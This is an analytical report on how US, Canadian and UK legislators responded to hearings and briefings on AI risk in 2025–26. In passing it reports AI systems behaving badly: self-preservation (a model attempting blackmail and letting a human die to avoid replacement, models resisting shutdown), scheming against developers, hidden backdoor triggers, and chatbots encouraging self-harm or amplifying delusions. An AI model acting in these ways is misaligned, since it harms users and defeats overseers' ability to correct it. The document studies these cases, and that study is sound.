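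He added that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested, so the result was not unique to Claude. That made it a better reason for worry than a single odd answer, but members would still have needed to know how artificial the scenarios were and how many of them ended in blackmail, and nobody asked.

### What members did with the blackmail test

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the test in Clark's newsletter. He stressed that it was an experiment, and said he was disturbed by the idea that his computer "could turn on me" and use his banking data. He asked Clark, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

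Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. That was a weak answer, because publishing a fault tells people it exists but does not fix it. The reassurance also holds only while companies choose to publish, and Clark then said Congress should think about how to keep them doing so. thezvi thought Anthropic should not have been reassuring anyone based on testing.

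Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that a developer could hide such behaviour in a model until a particular word or phrase triggered it. He said one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for this. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. His questions had moved from an American model that misbehaved in a test to a Chinese one that might have been designed to misbehave. He next asked Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make, and Mahnken named leaving everything to the free market and regulating too much.

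Krishnamoorthi asked about another Anthropic experiment. He said an AI called Alex had learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, and had been given the chance to let Kyle die. He asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark began to explain that Anthropic puts its models in extreme scenarios to see what they do. When Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, Clark said, "Correct." Members question witnesses in turns of about five minutes, which leaves little time to explain the conditions of an experiment.

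The exchange with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, connected the test most closely to a policy. Moran said he understood that AI would soon do its own research and rewrite its own rules, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how America could benefit from this while preventing Chinese systems from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI system to design its successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI system could build its own successors, which is a danger whoever owns the system. "I absolutely agree," Moran said, and finished by saying that America had to win the race.

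Moran had accepted a definite limit from a witness, which is better evidence that he had changed his view than an expression of alarm would be. But he had asked for a limit on China, and did not say whether it should apply to American companies. He had also come with the idea that AI would soon do its own research, so the witnesses may have sharpened a concern he already had.

Of the 14 members who asked questions, four raised loss of control: Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, and the Republicans Dunn and Moran. Tokuda asked what would happen if China, Russia or the United States lost control of an advanced system, and requested written answers because she had run out of time. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, also mentioned superintelligence, but as a goal to pursue with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

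Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He then asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad, and later whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Clark compared safety features to seat belts and airbags, which he said had helped to sell cars. Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" slow the country. Johnson's alarm did not lead him to favour caution, because the danger he had in mind was that America would lose the AI race.

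Journalists who covered the session disagreed about its importance. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier, though its author conceded that this might be wishful thinking. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on Johnson's question. In thezvi's judgement, most of the hearing was about beating China, which fits the count of four members in 14.

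The committee's later statements also suggest that its attention stayed on China. That same week, Moolenaar sent a letter proposing rules for countries that receive American AI, and the House Select Committee on China presented it as a way to win a new Cold War. A year later André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, opened another of the committee's AI hearings by recalling this one. According to remarks published by his office, he drew the lesson that the stakes of the competition with China "could not be higher".

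### The parents

At the May hearing Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had asked Altman, a new father, whether he would want his child's best friend to be an AI bot. "I do not," Altman said. He added that more people were relying on AI for emotional support, which he did not think was all bad but wanted to watch carefully. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 16 September his father Matthew testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Josh Hawley chaired.

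Two mothers testified with him. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), she describes chatbots on Character.AI that posed as romantic partners and as licensed psychotherapists. She said that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he should get help. The other mother, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had become violent and harmed himself after using the same platform, and was living in a residential treatment centre. She said a chatbot had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

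All three families had sued the companies, none of which had anyone there to respond. Hawley said he had asked Meta to send someone, and it had not. Testimony like this cannot show how common such cases are, or how a troubled teenager would have fared without the chatbot. But the parents could also draw on chat transcripts. Garcia attached some of her son's messages to her written statement. She said she had not been allowed to see the last ones because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

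Jane Doe asked Congress to require safety tests and outside certification of AI products for children before release. Altman had proposed something similar for powerful models in 2023, but in May 2025 he called prior approval disastrous. Nobody at the September hearing asked whether her proposal would help China. Two other witnesses, Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, put the cases in context.

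The senators were already concerned before the parents spoke. Hawley opened by saying that the companies knew what they were doing to children and did it for profit. He cited two Meta whistleblowers who had testified in the Senate the week before, and said the company had suppressed studies showing that its platforms harmed children. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat, recalled that when he chaired the full Judiciary Committee, it had voted unanimously for action on children's safety because "real people" had come to tell their stories and a distant issue "came close to home". He was probably thinking of the 2023 hearing with Kristen Bride and Emma Lembke. Durbin was thanking bereaved families, so he may have exaggerated the effect of their testimony, but the senators whose votes he described seldom agree.

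Two days later Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) quotes him telling the companies that their products were responsible for harm to children. The investigation was already under way, but the letters cited the parents' testimony.

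### Two bills from the same two senators

In all three hearings, a leading member announced a bill before any witness had spoken. Cruz promised a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme that lets companies test products under looser rules. Krishnamoorthi was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He said no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe". Durbin described his AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm caused by their systems. The witnesses' oral testimony could not have inspired these proposals, although their written evidence or earlier conversations might have.

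Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, his partner in the 2023 hearings, introduced two more bills within six weeks of the parents' testimony. The first, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 29 September 2025, dealt with the dangers of advanced AI rather than harm to children. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control and use as a weapon by an adversary. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

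The second, the GUARD Act of 28 October, would bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship, romance or therapy. Companies would have to check users' ages, and chatbots would have to tell every user that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The act would also make it a crime to knowingly offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content.

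The GUARD Act closely matches Garcia's account, including the chatbot that never said it was a machine and the false claim to be a therapist. These shared details are better evidence of her influence than a shared subject alone would be. But her allegations had been public since she sued in 2024, so the senators did not need a hearing to learn them. The hearing probably contributed more to the bill's timing and its support among colleagues than to its contents.

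The Evaluation Act grew out of the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had announced in 2023, not out of the parents' testimony. It put into legal text a concern that Blumenthal had voiced since July of that year. Hawley's position had changed more. In 2023 he had worried mainly about who would own AI, and now he was sponsoring a bill that named loss of control as a danger. His distrust of the companies, which had drawn him to the subject, was an equally good reason to regulate chatbots for children.

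The two bills are evidence against a strong version of the distraction argument, in which senators who take up catastrophic risk lose interest in present harms. Hawley and Blumenthal took up both within a month. They are only two senators, though, and both had campaigned for years on what technology companies do to children. Introducing a second bill also takes little effort, whereas hearing time and floor votes are scarce, so work on catastrophic risk could still take those away from present harms.

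More senators joined a fight that summer over state laws. House Republicans had passed a large budget bill that would ban states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and Cruz defended a version that would withhold some federal money from states that enforced them. Transformer reported that Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul, all Republicans, had asked their leader to remove the provision. It threatened state laws on chatbots and deepfakes as well as any on catastrophic risk, so a senator worried about either kind of harm had a reason to oppose it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove it.

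## The Canadian committees of 2025–26

Canada's Parliament studied both kinds of risk at about the same time as Congress, but it divided the work among several committees. In 2025 and 2026, House of Commons committees on ethics, industry and heritage and Senate committees on human rights and social affairs all studied AI. Each had its own remit and chose its own witnesses, so they can be compared. The ethics committee examined superintelligence in the most depth. Over ten weeks, largely the same members heard repeated warnings, then spent an hour with the minister responsible for AI.

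### What the ethics committee started with

The Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics had already studied one form of AI, facial recognition, and published a report on it in October 2022. The House debated the report two years later, and the summary on openparliament.ca (2024) lists the members' worries as privacy, mass surveillance and algorithmic bias. Members also called for a moratorium on some uses, and one complained that the government had not carried out any of the report's recommendations (openparliament.ca, 2024). The government's main response was Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with rules for AI, but the bill died before Parliament passed it.

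The committee had begun with present harms, and one member, Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, raised the risk of extinction. He proposed the new study, and the committee adopted his motion on 17 September 2025. He told the first witnesses that he had read a statement by leading AI researchers comparing the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war. "It blew me away," he said. He called it the "Statement on Superintelligence", which is a more recent appeal for a ban, but the words he cited came from the 2023 extinction statement.

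A one-sentence statement with famous signatories persuaded a legislator to start an inquiry, which is an unusually clear case of expert authority leading to action. The British calls for evidence of 2017 and 2022 had not mentioned superintelligence, but one of the first Canadian witnesses noted that Thériault's motion did. Members' later questions about superintelligence should therefore be read as questions about a topic already on their agenda.

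### A lawyer and an alignment researcher

The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 019* (2025) records the first session, held on 26 November 2025. Antoine Guilmain, a data protection lawyer, warned against assuming that newer, faster or heavier laws are better. He said that existing laws on privacy, copyright and liability already apply to AI, and that regulators mostly lack the resources to use them. He gave the example of a gym in a Quebec village that wants AI to correct its members' movements. Under the European Union's AI Act, he said, the gym would have to pay for compliance assessments, written procedures and human oversight. He said he could not define superintelligence, though he was not unconcerned about it.

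The other witness was Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had attended Senator Schumer's forum on risk in 2023. Thériault read him a newspaper account of the test in which Claude attempted blackmail, and stressed that nobody had asked the model to do it. Bourgon explained why researchers had expected such behaviour. A system trying to achieve almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops people from changing the goal, so developers don't need to build in a desire to survive. He called these tendencies "convergent instrumental drives".

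The argument explains why a capable system with goals would have a reason to resist its owners. It doesn't show that any particular system pursues its goals consistently enough to act on that reason, and Bourgon said that the attempts at resistance seen so far looked "kind of silly". He also said that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test proves less than it used to. He didn't mention that the same doubt applies to bad behaviour, since a model that recognises a staged scene may be playing along.

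He proposed an "off-switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to halt development of the most powerful systems. Governments would build these means now and use them if they later agreed to.

Most of the members were cautious. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, sorted opinion into doomers, realists and enthusiasts, and recalled that scientists had once said travelling in a car at 100 km an hour would kill a person. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal who said he had used AI for more than 30 years, asked whether it would be better to regulate how people use a technology than how companies develop it. Michael Cooper, another Conservative, asked about the cost of European rules to business. His colleague Michael Barrett asked whether the worst case called for a moratorium on development. Bourgon answered that one country slowing down alone would not stop the others, so an agreement had to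 come first.

### Who would gain from a ban

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture, testified in the first hour of the next meeting, on 1 December. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 020* (2025), Leahy also advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that had been campaigning among UK lawmakers, and Alfour helped to found it. Leahy pointed to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop people from inventing something, which neither treaty had to do.

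Alfour explained more carefully why countries might agree. He thought that superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, so every country would gain from banning it at home, whatever the others did. But its precursors, such as data centres and hacking tools, are useful, and a country that restricted them alone would lose the benefits while its rivals went ahead. He therefore wanted national bans on superintelligence and an international agreement on precursors.

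The case for a national ban depends on nobody being able to control the finished system, because a government that thought it could would have a strong reason to race. Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. Alfour answered that everyone would lose if any country built superintelligence. He conceded that before that point "there is an actual race", because countries can still steer their systems and benefit from making them stronger.

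The House of Commons transcript suggests that some members were now more worried. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, called the testimony "very disturbing" and asked whether global rules could prevent the dangers. Sari accepted the witnesses' account of the extent of the risk. He pointed out that borders matter for nuclear weapons but not for software that people can use anywhere. He was not very optimistic about an international agreement because he saw a race in quantum servers and facilities. Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, asked whether the government was right to list commercialisation first among its AI priorities.

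### Chatbots and extinction before one panel

On 26 January 2026 the committee heard about both kinds of risk. Barrett asked Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who heads the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada, for "specific evidence-based risks" that justified urgent action (House of Commons, *Evidence, Number 024*, 2026). Tessari L'Allié listed teenagers' suicides, scams and the loss of jobs for young people. He admitted that these would not by themselves justify action across the whole government, but said they mattered because of "where they're headed."

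He also made an argument that both Lords committees had neglected, that precautions take time. He compared current AI to a bear cub. A law against scratches and bites might take five years to pass, by which time the cub would be a full-grown grizzly. He did not know whether superhuman AI was two years away or twenty, but he thought governments should prepare for the shorter period because they could always use extra time but could not recover lost time.

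Barrett still put present harms first. "We might first have to address these very real and serious challenges," he said, meaning deepfakes, abuse images and chatbots that encourage suicide. Cooper also concentrated on chatbots. He described the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced three months earlier, and asked what Tessari L'Allié thought of its three main provisions. In November he had worried about the burden of regulation, but now he spoke of "a need for regulation". Harm to children probably explains the change, though the two conversations were about different rules.

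Etienne Brisson testified that a relative in his fifties, with no history of mental illness, had started using ChatGPT to write a book and within six days was completely convinced that it was alive. Soon afterwards the man was in a psychiatric ward. Brisson founded the Human Line Project for people with similar experiences, and in eight months it had collected about 300 cases of psychosis, including 82 hospitalisations. Like the parents' testimony in Washington, these reports cannot show how common such cases are.

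Brisson's panel also included Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, and Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. Adler connected Brisson's subject to Miotti's. He said OpenAI had wanted a chatbot that people would enjoy talking to, but had accidentally made one that amplified whatever users told it, including paranoid delusions. The company had not tested for this fault, he said, although he had run such tests himself for less than a dollar. He called this case "easy mode" because the misbehaviour was obvious, whereas later systems were learning to hide theirs.

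Adler's evidence supports two steps in the argument for catastrophic risk, that developers cannot reliably predict how their systems will behave and that competition makes them skip checks. It doesn't support the further step, that a system might be able and inclined to overpower people, because a flattering chatbot has no plan to do so. But a committee member who accepted his account would have reason to doubt any company's assurances about a more dangerous system.

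In the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI had said that its moderation software could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Cooper asked Adler how that fitted with what had happened to Raine. Adler, who had helped to create the software, gave an answer that few outside experts could have given. He said that companies talk about what their safeguards can do, which differs from what the safeguards do in practice.

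Barrett granted that superintelligence was "an existential crisis for our species" but asked about deepfakes first. Adler replied that both dangers resulted from the same competition. Sari went beyond the evidence, telling the panel that superintelligence already existed and was "taking over as we speak", which neither Adler nor Miotti had said. Blumenthal had similarly overstated the evidence in 2023 by shortening the timeline in Bengio's forecast. Nobody on the panel corrected Sari, and Brisson made the mistake worse by replying that such systems could already train themselves.

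### Three professors and two remedies

A week later, on 2 February, the committee questioned David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI. Krueger expected superintelligence in about five years. Aguirre said that many of the people building these systems put the odds of extinction at 10 to 20%, which he compared to Russian roulette. The witnesses agreed about the danger but proposed two quite different remedies, as the House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 025* (2026) shows.

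Krueger wanted governments to immediately stop companies from making the most advanced AI chips. Only a few companies can make them, so he thought a halt would be easier to enforce than rules about software. Aguirre suggested building controls into the chips so that inspectors could verify how the chips were being used and shut them down.

Tegmark complained that there was "less regulation on AI than on sandwiches". He proposed treating AI like medicine, so that companies would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before selling it, and said he was not asking for a pause. He would begin with chatbots for children, because politicians of every kind already supported rules for them, and then add tests for whether a product could help with bioweapons or overthrow a government.

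Tegmark's plan would be stricter than it sounded. Krueger had just told the committee that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If so, no company could pass the last of Tegmark's tests, and his rule would effectively ban the sale of the most powerful general systems. The rule would also leave a gap, since a company could lose control of a model before offering it for sale. When Sari asked how anyone could oversee systems that learn faster than people can follow, Tegmark called for a ban on AI that builds better AI, which would close part of that gap.

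Thériault was impatient with the comparison to consumer products, saying that something like a parental control was easier to manage than the race to superintelligence. His objection suggests a drawback to Tegmark's approach. Starting with children wins allies, but a legislature may go no further than protecting them.

The sandwich line was also an exaggeration, since in the second hour that day Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, described investigations of TikTok, OpenAI and the Grok chatbot under existing law. But he can only recommend changes. Aylo, which runs Pornhub, had refused to adopt two of his recommendations, and he has to go to court to enforce them. He asked Parliament for the power to issue orders. Members could act on this request immediately, and Barrett, Hardy and Leslie Church, a Liberal, all pursued it.

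### What members took to the minister

Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence, appeared before the committee on 5 February after ten requests, by Thériault's count. The committee had asked for two hours and got one. The House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 026* (2026) shows which subjects members chose to raise with a minister who could act on them.

| Member | To witnesses, November–December 2025 | To AI witnesses, January–February 2026 | To the minister |
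|---|---|---|---|
| Thériault, Bloc | Loss of control, the off-switch | A global ban and how to verify it | Superintelligence, a pause, cyber-attacks |
| Barrett, Conservative | A moratorium, rivals outside a treaty | Deepfakes, minimum guardrails, how to start a pause | A faulty tax chatbot, government records, deepfakes |
| Hardy, Conservative | Whether AI differs from earlier inventions | Jobs, water use, why companies race | Electricity for data centres |
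| Cooper, Conservative | The cost of European rules | Chatbots and children | A grant to the AI company Cohere |
| Lapointe, Liberal | Gaps in the law, global rules | International coordination, comparison with nuclear weapons | The national strategy and its funding |
| Sari, Liberal | Regulating development or use | Control of superintelligence, human oversight | Recruiting talent, digital sovereignty |

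Of the eight members who questioned Solomon, only Thériault asked about superintelligence. Hardy spoke next and began, "I am completely changing the subject." The month before, he had asked Adler why companies would build something they could not control.

Party roles explain much of this. Sari sits on the government's side and said his questions were "primarily meant to reassure Canadians". Cooper was pursuing a scandal, alleging that $240 million in public money for Cohere had gone to an American company, CoreWeave. Ministers answer for spending and bills, so a member with five minutes will naturally choose a subject on which the minister can be caught out. The other members, like the British MPs who questioned Donelan, may still have been worried, but not enough to set aside the usual business.

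Thériault's questions show the effect of the witnesses more clearly. He used their distinction between specialised tools and general AI, and he repeated Aguirre's Russian roulette analogy, telling the minister that experts disagreed only about whether the gun held one, two or three bullets. In a six-shot revolver, one bullet means a 17% chance of death, which matches Aguirre's figure, and three mean 50%. Thériault had been worried before he met any of the witnesses, but he now had details, and a policy that he attributed to Miotti.

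Solomon replied that the job was "not to be cheerleaders or doomsayers". He said Hinton and Bengio were worried, while Rich Sutton, who leads an AI institute in Alberta, had a slightly different view. There was not much consensus, he said. Thériault pointed to more than 350 signatures and said, "So don't tell me there is no consensus." Both overstated what their evidence showed. The signatures show that many experts are worried but not what proportion of the field shares that worry, and one dissenter doesn't show that the field is divided.

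Asked whether he would back a pause, Solomon said the government had invested $50 million in its AI safety institute. He had earlier described the government's $2 billion plan for computing power, which costs forty times as much. On cyber-attacks run by AI, he cited a cybersecurity bill and money for quantum technology, which mainly addresses a different threat. After he left, Thériault asked the senior official, Mark Schaan, about a treaty. Schaan listed a network of safety institutes, an agreement with Germany and support for Bengio's research organisation, none of which would prohibit anything.

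Barrett got a more definite response on deepfakes. Bill C-16 would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent, but Conservatives opposed its changes to mandatory prison sentences. Barrett offered to help pass the deepfake provisions quickly if the government split the bill. Solomon could not agree on another minister's behalf, but promised to pass the offer on. Members of opposing parties were ready to bargain over a harm they all recognised, but had nothing comparable to bargain over on superintelligence.

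### How independent the warnings were

Thériault told the minister that a consensus had emerged before the committee. This was true of the witnesses who specialised in the subject. Nine people on these panels warned about superintelligence, and no AI researcher on the panels argued that the danger was small. Guilmain, a lawyer, disagreed about priorities and said he could not define superintelligence.

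The nine were also not all independent of one another. Leahy, Alfour and Miotti had ties to ControlAI, and Aguirre and Tegmark came from the Future of Life Institute. Leahy in December and Miotti in January made nearly the same three recommendations, that Canada should declare superintelligence a security threat, work towards an international ban and prohibit its development at home. At least five of the nine cited the 2023 extinction statement, which Thériault had already read, and Krueger said he had initiated it. Hearing its supporters repeat the statement should not have raised anyone's estimate of the danger, though their arguments and Adler's account of OpenAI could have.

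The transcripts don't record which member suggested which witness. Miotti told the committee that ControlAI had started briefing Canadian lawmakers, so the group may have influenced the witness list. Or Thériault may have looked for people who shared the concern that led him to propose the study. In either case, the witnesses' warnings would be a poor guide to what a wider choice of experts would have said. In February, Lapointe pointed out a different imbalance, that the committee had heard from only one woman.

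### The other committees

The ethics committee does not appear to have published a report on its study by early December 2026, so its members have not had to decide together how much weight to give extinction. The heritage committee reported in April. Its members want visible, standardised labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). Cooper and Church had both asked Tessari L'Allié about labels in January, and he called them "a bare minimum", but a committee responsible for culture and broadcasting was better placed to recommend them.

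According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), the Senate's human rights committee was examining what AI means for human rights, vulnerable groups and the right to work on 23 February. Ten weeks later it was already considering a draft report, and it has since published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Its remit directed the committee towards present harms and future job losses before it heard any witnesses. The social affairs committee has until 31 December 2026 to deliver its final report, according to the Senate of Canada.

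In April a witness told a Senate committee that Ottawa should recognise superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban it, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026). Leahy and Miotti had used similar wording in the House. The witness also linked superintelligence to the erosion of democracy, which legislators may find easier to take up than extinction.

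The House industry committee studied AI as it affected particular industries. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, reports that the committee held its last meeting on AI on 16 June and was expected to report in the autumn. Giuliani describes discussion of defence systems, autonomous weapons and public trust, though a disarmament group would naturally focus on weapons. The committee did hear from Tessari L'Allié, who reminded members that he had warned them two years earlier about systems much more powerful than chatbots, according to the House of Commons transcript. The two committees therefore differed more in what they were asked to study than in whether they heard the warnings.

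The influence of witnesses will be harder to trace in any report that comes out now. In September 2026, the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for action on the danger to humanity, and President Trump strongly opposed it (Karadeglija, 2026, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, The Canadian Press). Members drafting recommendations that autumn would have had that dispute in mind as well as testimony from the previous winter.

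By December, MPs of several parties were interested in a permanent House committee on AI, according to *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026). On such a committee, the same members could question witnesses and ministers over several years, and they would not have to fit superintelligence into a remit written for privacy, culture or industry.

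## Private briefings of UK parliamentarians, 2024–26

By the time its head, Andrea Miotti, testified to the Canadian ethics committee in January 2026, ControlAI had spent more than a year privately giving British parliamentarians the same warning. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez, usually with one colleague, explained the danger and then asked the parliamentarian to support a statement about extinction. The briefings show more directly than a hearing how often a prepared case for catastrophic risk leads to a commitment, because each parliamentarian heard one side and decided alone, without other witnesses or a committee report to agree on. However, only the campaigners have described what happened in the briefings.

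García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the total (about 59 MPs, or 9% of the House of Commons), peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed the statement. By February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters.

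### What worked in the meetings

García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80–85% of the people she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they were glad to hear about its risks. They also liked being able to ask "silly questions".

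She learned to open by quoting the 2023 extinction statement and handing over the list of signatories. If she opened by saying herself that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener would ask "How so?", and she would have to prove it without any authority of her own. Parliamentarians would scan the list, and some remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explained what the signatories were worried about. The same statement had led Luc Thériault to propose the Canadian study.

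The list was a fair reason for someone who had never seen it to take the danger more seriously, though it leaves out the experts who disagree. Some parliamentarians objected that company heads exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. These examples answer the charge of self-interest, but they don't show that the warnings are correct.

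She summed up how developers train AI with the slogan that it is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they make a modern AI system by feeding large amounts of data to a network that learns patterns from it. Inspecting the network reveals little about how it works. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. The slogan supports the claim that developers cannot fully predict their systems, but not the claim that those systems will be hostile.

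She wanted short lines like this because parliamentarians who sign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues. She also used examples of model behaviour, such as models scheming against their developers in tests by Apollo Research, and a Times article about ChatGPT trying to avoid being shut down. She had to prepare listeners for these examples because some assumed that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme. The Lords committee of 2017–18 had made a similar mistake when it relied on a witness who equated general AI with conscious machines. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

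Comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove them safe, were easy to follow, but the conversation could drift from AI to bridges. Press articles and polls helped show that voters cared. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped run, 87% of people wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Constituents also used ControlAI's website to email their MPs.

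One parliamentarian interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, she brought up possible next steps earlier in her briefings. The Lords had the same problem with Nick Bostrom in 2017, when members asked for practical solutions and he offered a statement of purpose.

### Whether anyone would sign "extinction"

When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Their warning resembles the common advice to lead with more immediate harms. She kept the word because the experts had used it, and because she thought a few early opinions were too small a sample to justify changing something so important. The statement has since gained more than 100 signatures, so the warning was wrong.

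The statement's wording made it easier to sign, however. Supporters endorsed a sentence reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads had called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. That is true whatever one thinks of the risk, so supporters did not have to say themselves that AI might cause extinction. They did assert directly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they agreed that the UK should deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation". Labour had made that promise, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting the party. The statement did not mention a ban, which ControlAI raised later, once parliamentarians knew more about the subject.

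Other objections were about whether action was needed or possible. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, and García Martínez asked whether boards always work perfectly. Others said that a country unable to remove suicide videos from the internet could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. She answered that this was a reason to act before release. Her answer is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that a rule would work. Peers later raised that doubt in public.

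### How far to trust the figures

García Martínez has an interest in showing that her work succeeds, though she is open about early failures. Because support for the statement is public, the number of signatures is harder to inflate than her account of why people signed. She says parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she looks instead for actions such as signing or introducing a colleague.

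The parliamentarians chose to accept her invitation, and those with some interest in AI were more likely to do so. The signing rate among everyone she invited must therefore be lower than one in three. If one in five had accepted, for example, the signatories would be about 7% of those invited. There is also no comparison group of similar parliamentarians who were not briefed, so it is impossible to tell how many would have signed anyway, perhaps after reading a newspaper.

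ControlAI could have tested whether its invitations led parliamentarians to mention superintelligence more often in Parliament by inviting a random half of a list of members first and comparing the two halves before inviting the rest. This would have taken little extra work, since it already searched Hansard, the official record, for what members had said before it met them.

Signing is also easy, because it takes no parliamentary time and peers have no voters to answer to. A member who once thought the danger negligible and now gave it a 2% chance could sign as readily as one who thought it likely. In the terms used for committees, the signatures are commitments, and they are weak evidence of how much anyone's views changed.

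### Growth after 40 or 50 supporters

García Martínez says that the first supporters were the hardest to get, because taking a stance seemed riskier when no colleague had done so. The number of supporters rose steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as she gave more briefings, then rose faster than the briefings could explain. Supporters introduced her to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Her figures for the two periods fit this account.

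| Period | New parliamentarians briefed | New supporters (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 to mid-May 2025 | Just over 70 | 25 |
| Mid-May 2025 to February 2026 | About 55 | At least 75 |

In the second period she gained more supporters than she gave briefings, so at least 20 people must have signed without a briefing from her or long after one. If only one in three of the newly briefed had signed, as in the first period, the number who did so would be nearer 60.

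This is what one would expect from social proof, the tendency to judge a position by who already holds it. Suppose that, of 100 members, one will sign without waiting for anyone, a second will sign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 will sign. If the second member had needed two colleagues instead of one, only the first would have signed, even though the argument and the other 99 members were the same. The final total therefore depends partly on how many colleagues each member was waiting for, so it is a poor measure of how convincing the briefings were.

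Later signatures are also weaker evidence about the argument than early ones. A member can infer from a colleague's signature that supporting the statement is safe, but learns nothing about AI from it unless the colleague has looked into the matter independently. García Martínez also attributes the growth to sexual deepfakes, which made AI harms harder to ignore, and to visible progress in the technology. Both became more noticeable in the same months, so they could account for some of the acceleration.

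### What reached the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, that autonomous systems might evade human oversight. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard, records twelve speakers besides the minister. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, thanked its advisers for their briefings. Half of the twelve quoted AI scientists or company heads on the danger. Baroness Cass, who spoke eighth, said she could drop some of her quotations because other peers had already used them.

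Parliamentarians' wording is better evidence of the briefings' influence than their choice of subject. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that developers grow AI systems rather than build them piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, quoted Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI works. Both lines were in García Martínez's list of memorable arguments from 2025. Fairfax asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. ControlAI's allies made nearly the same requests to the Canadian committee that winter.

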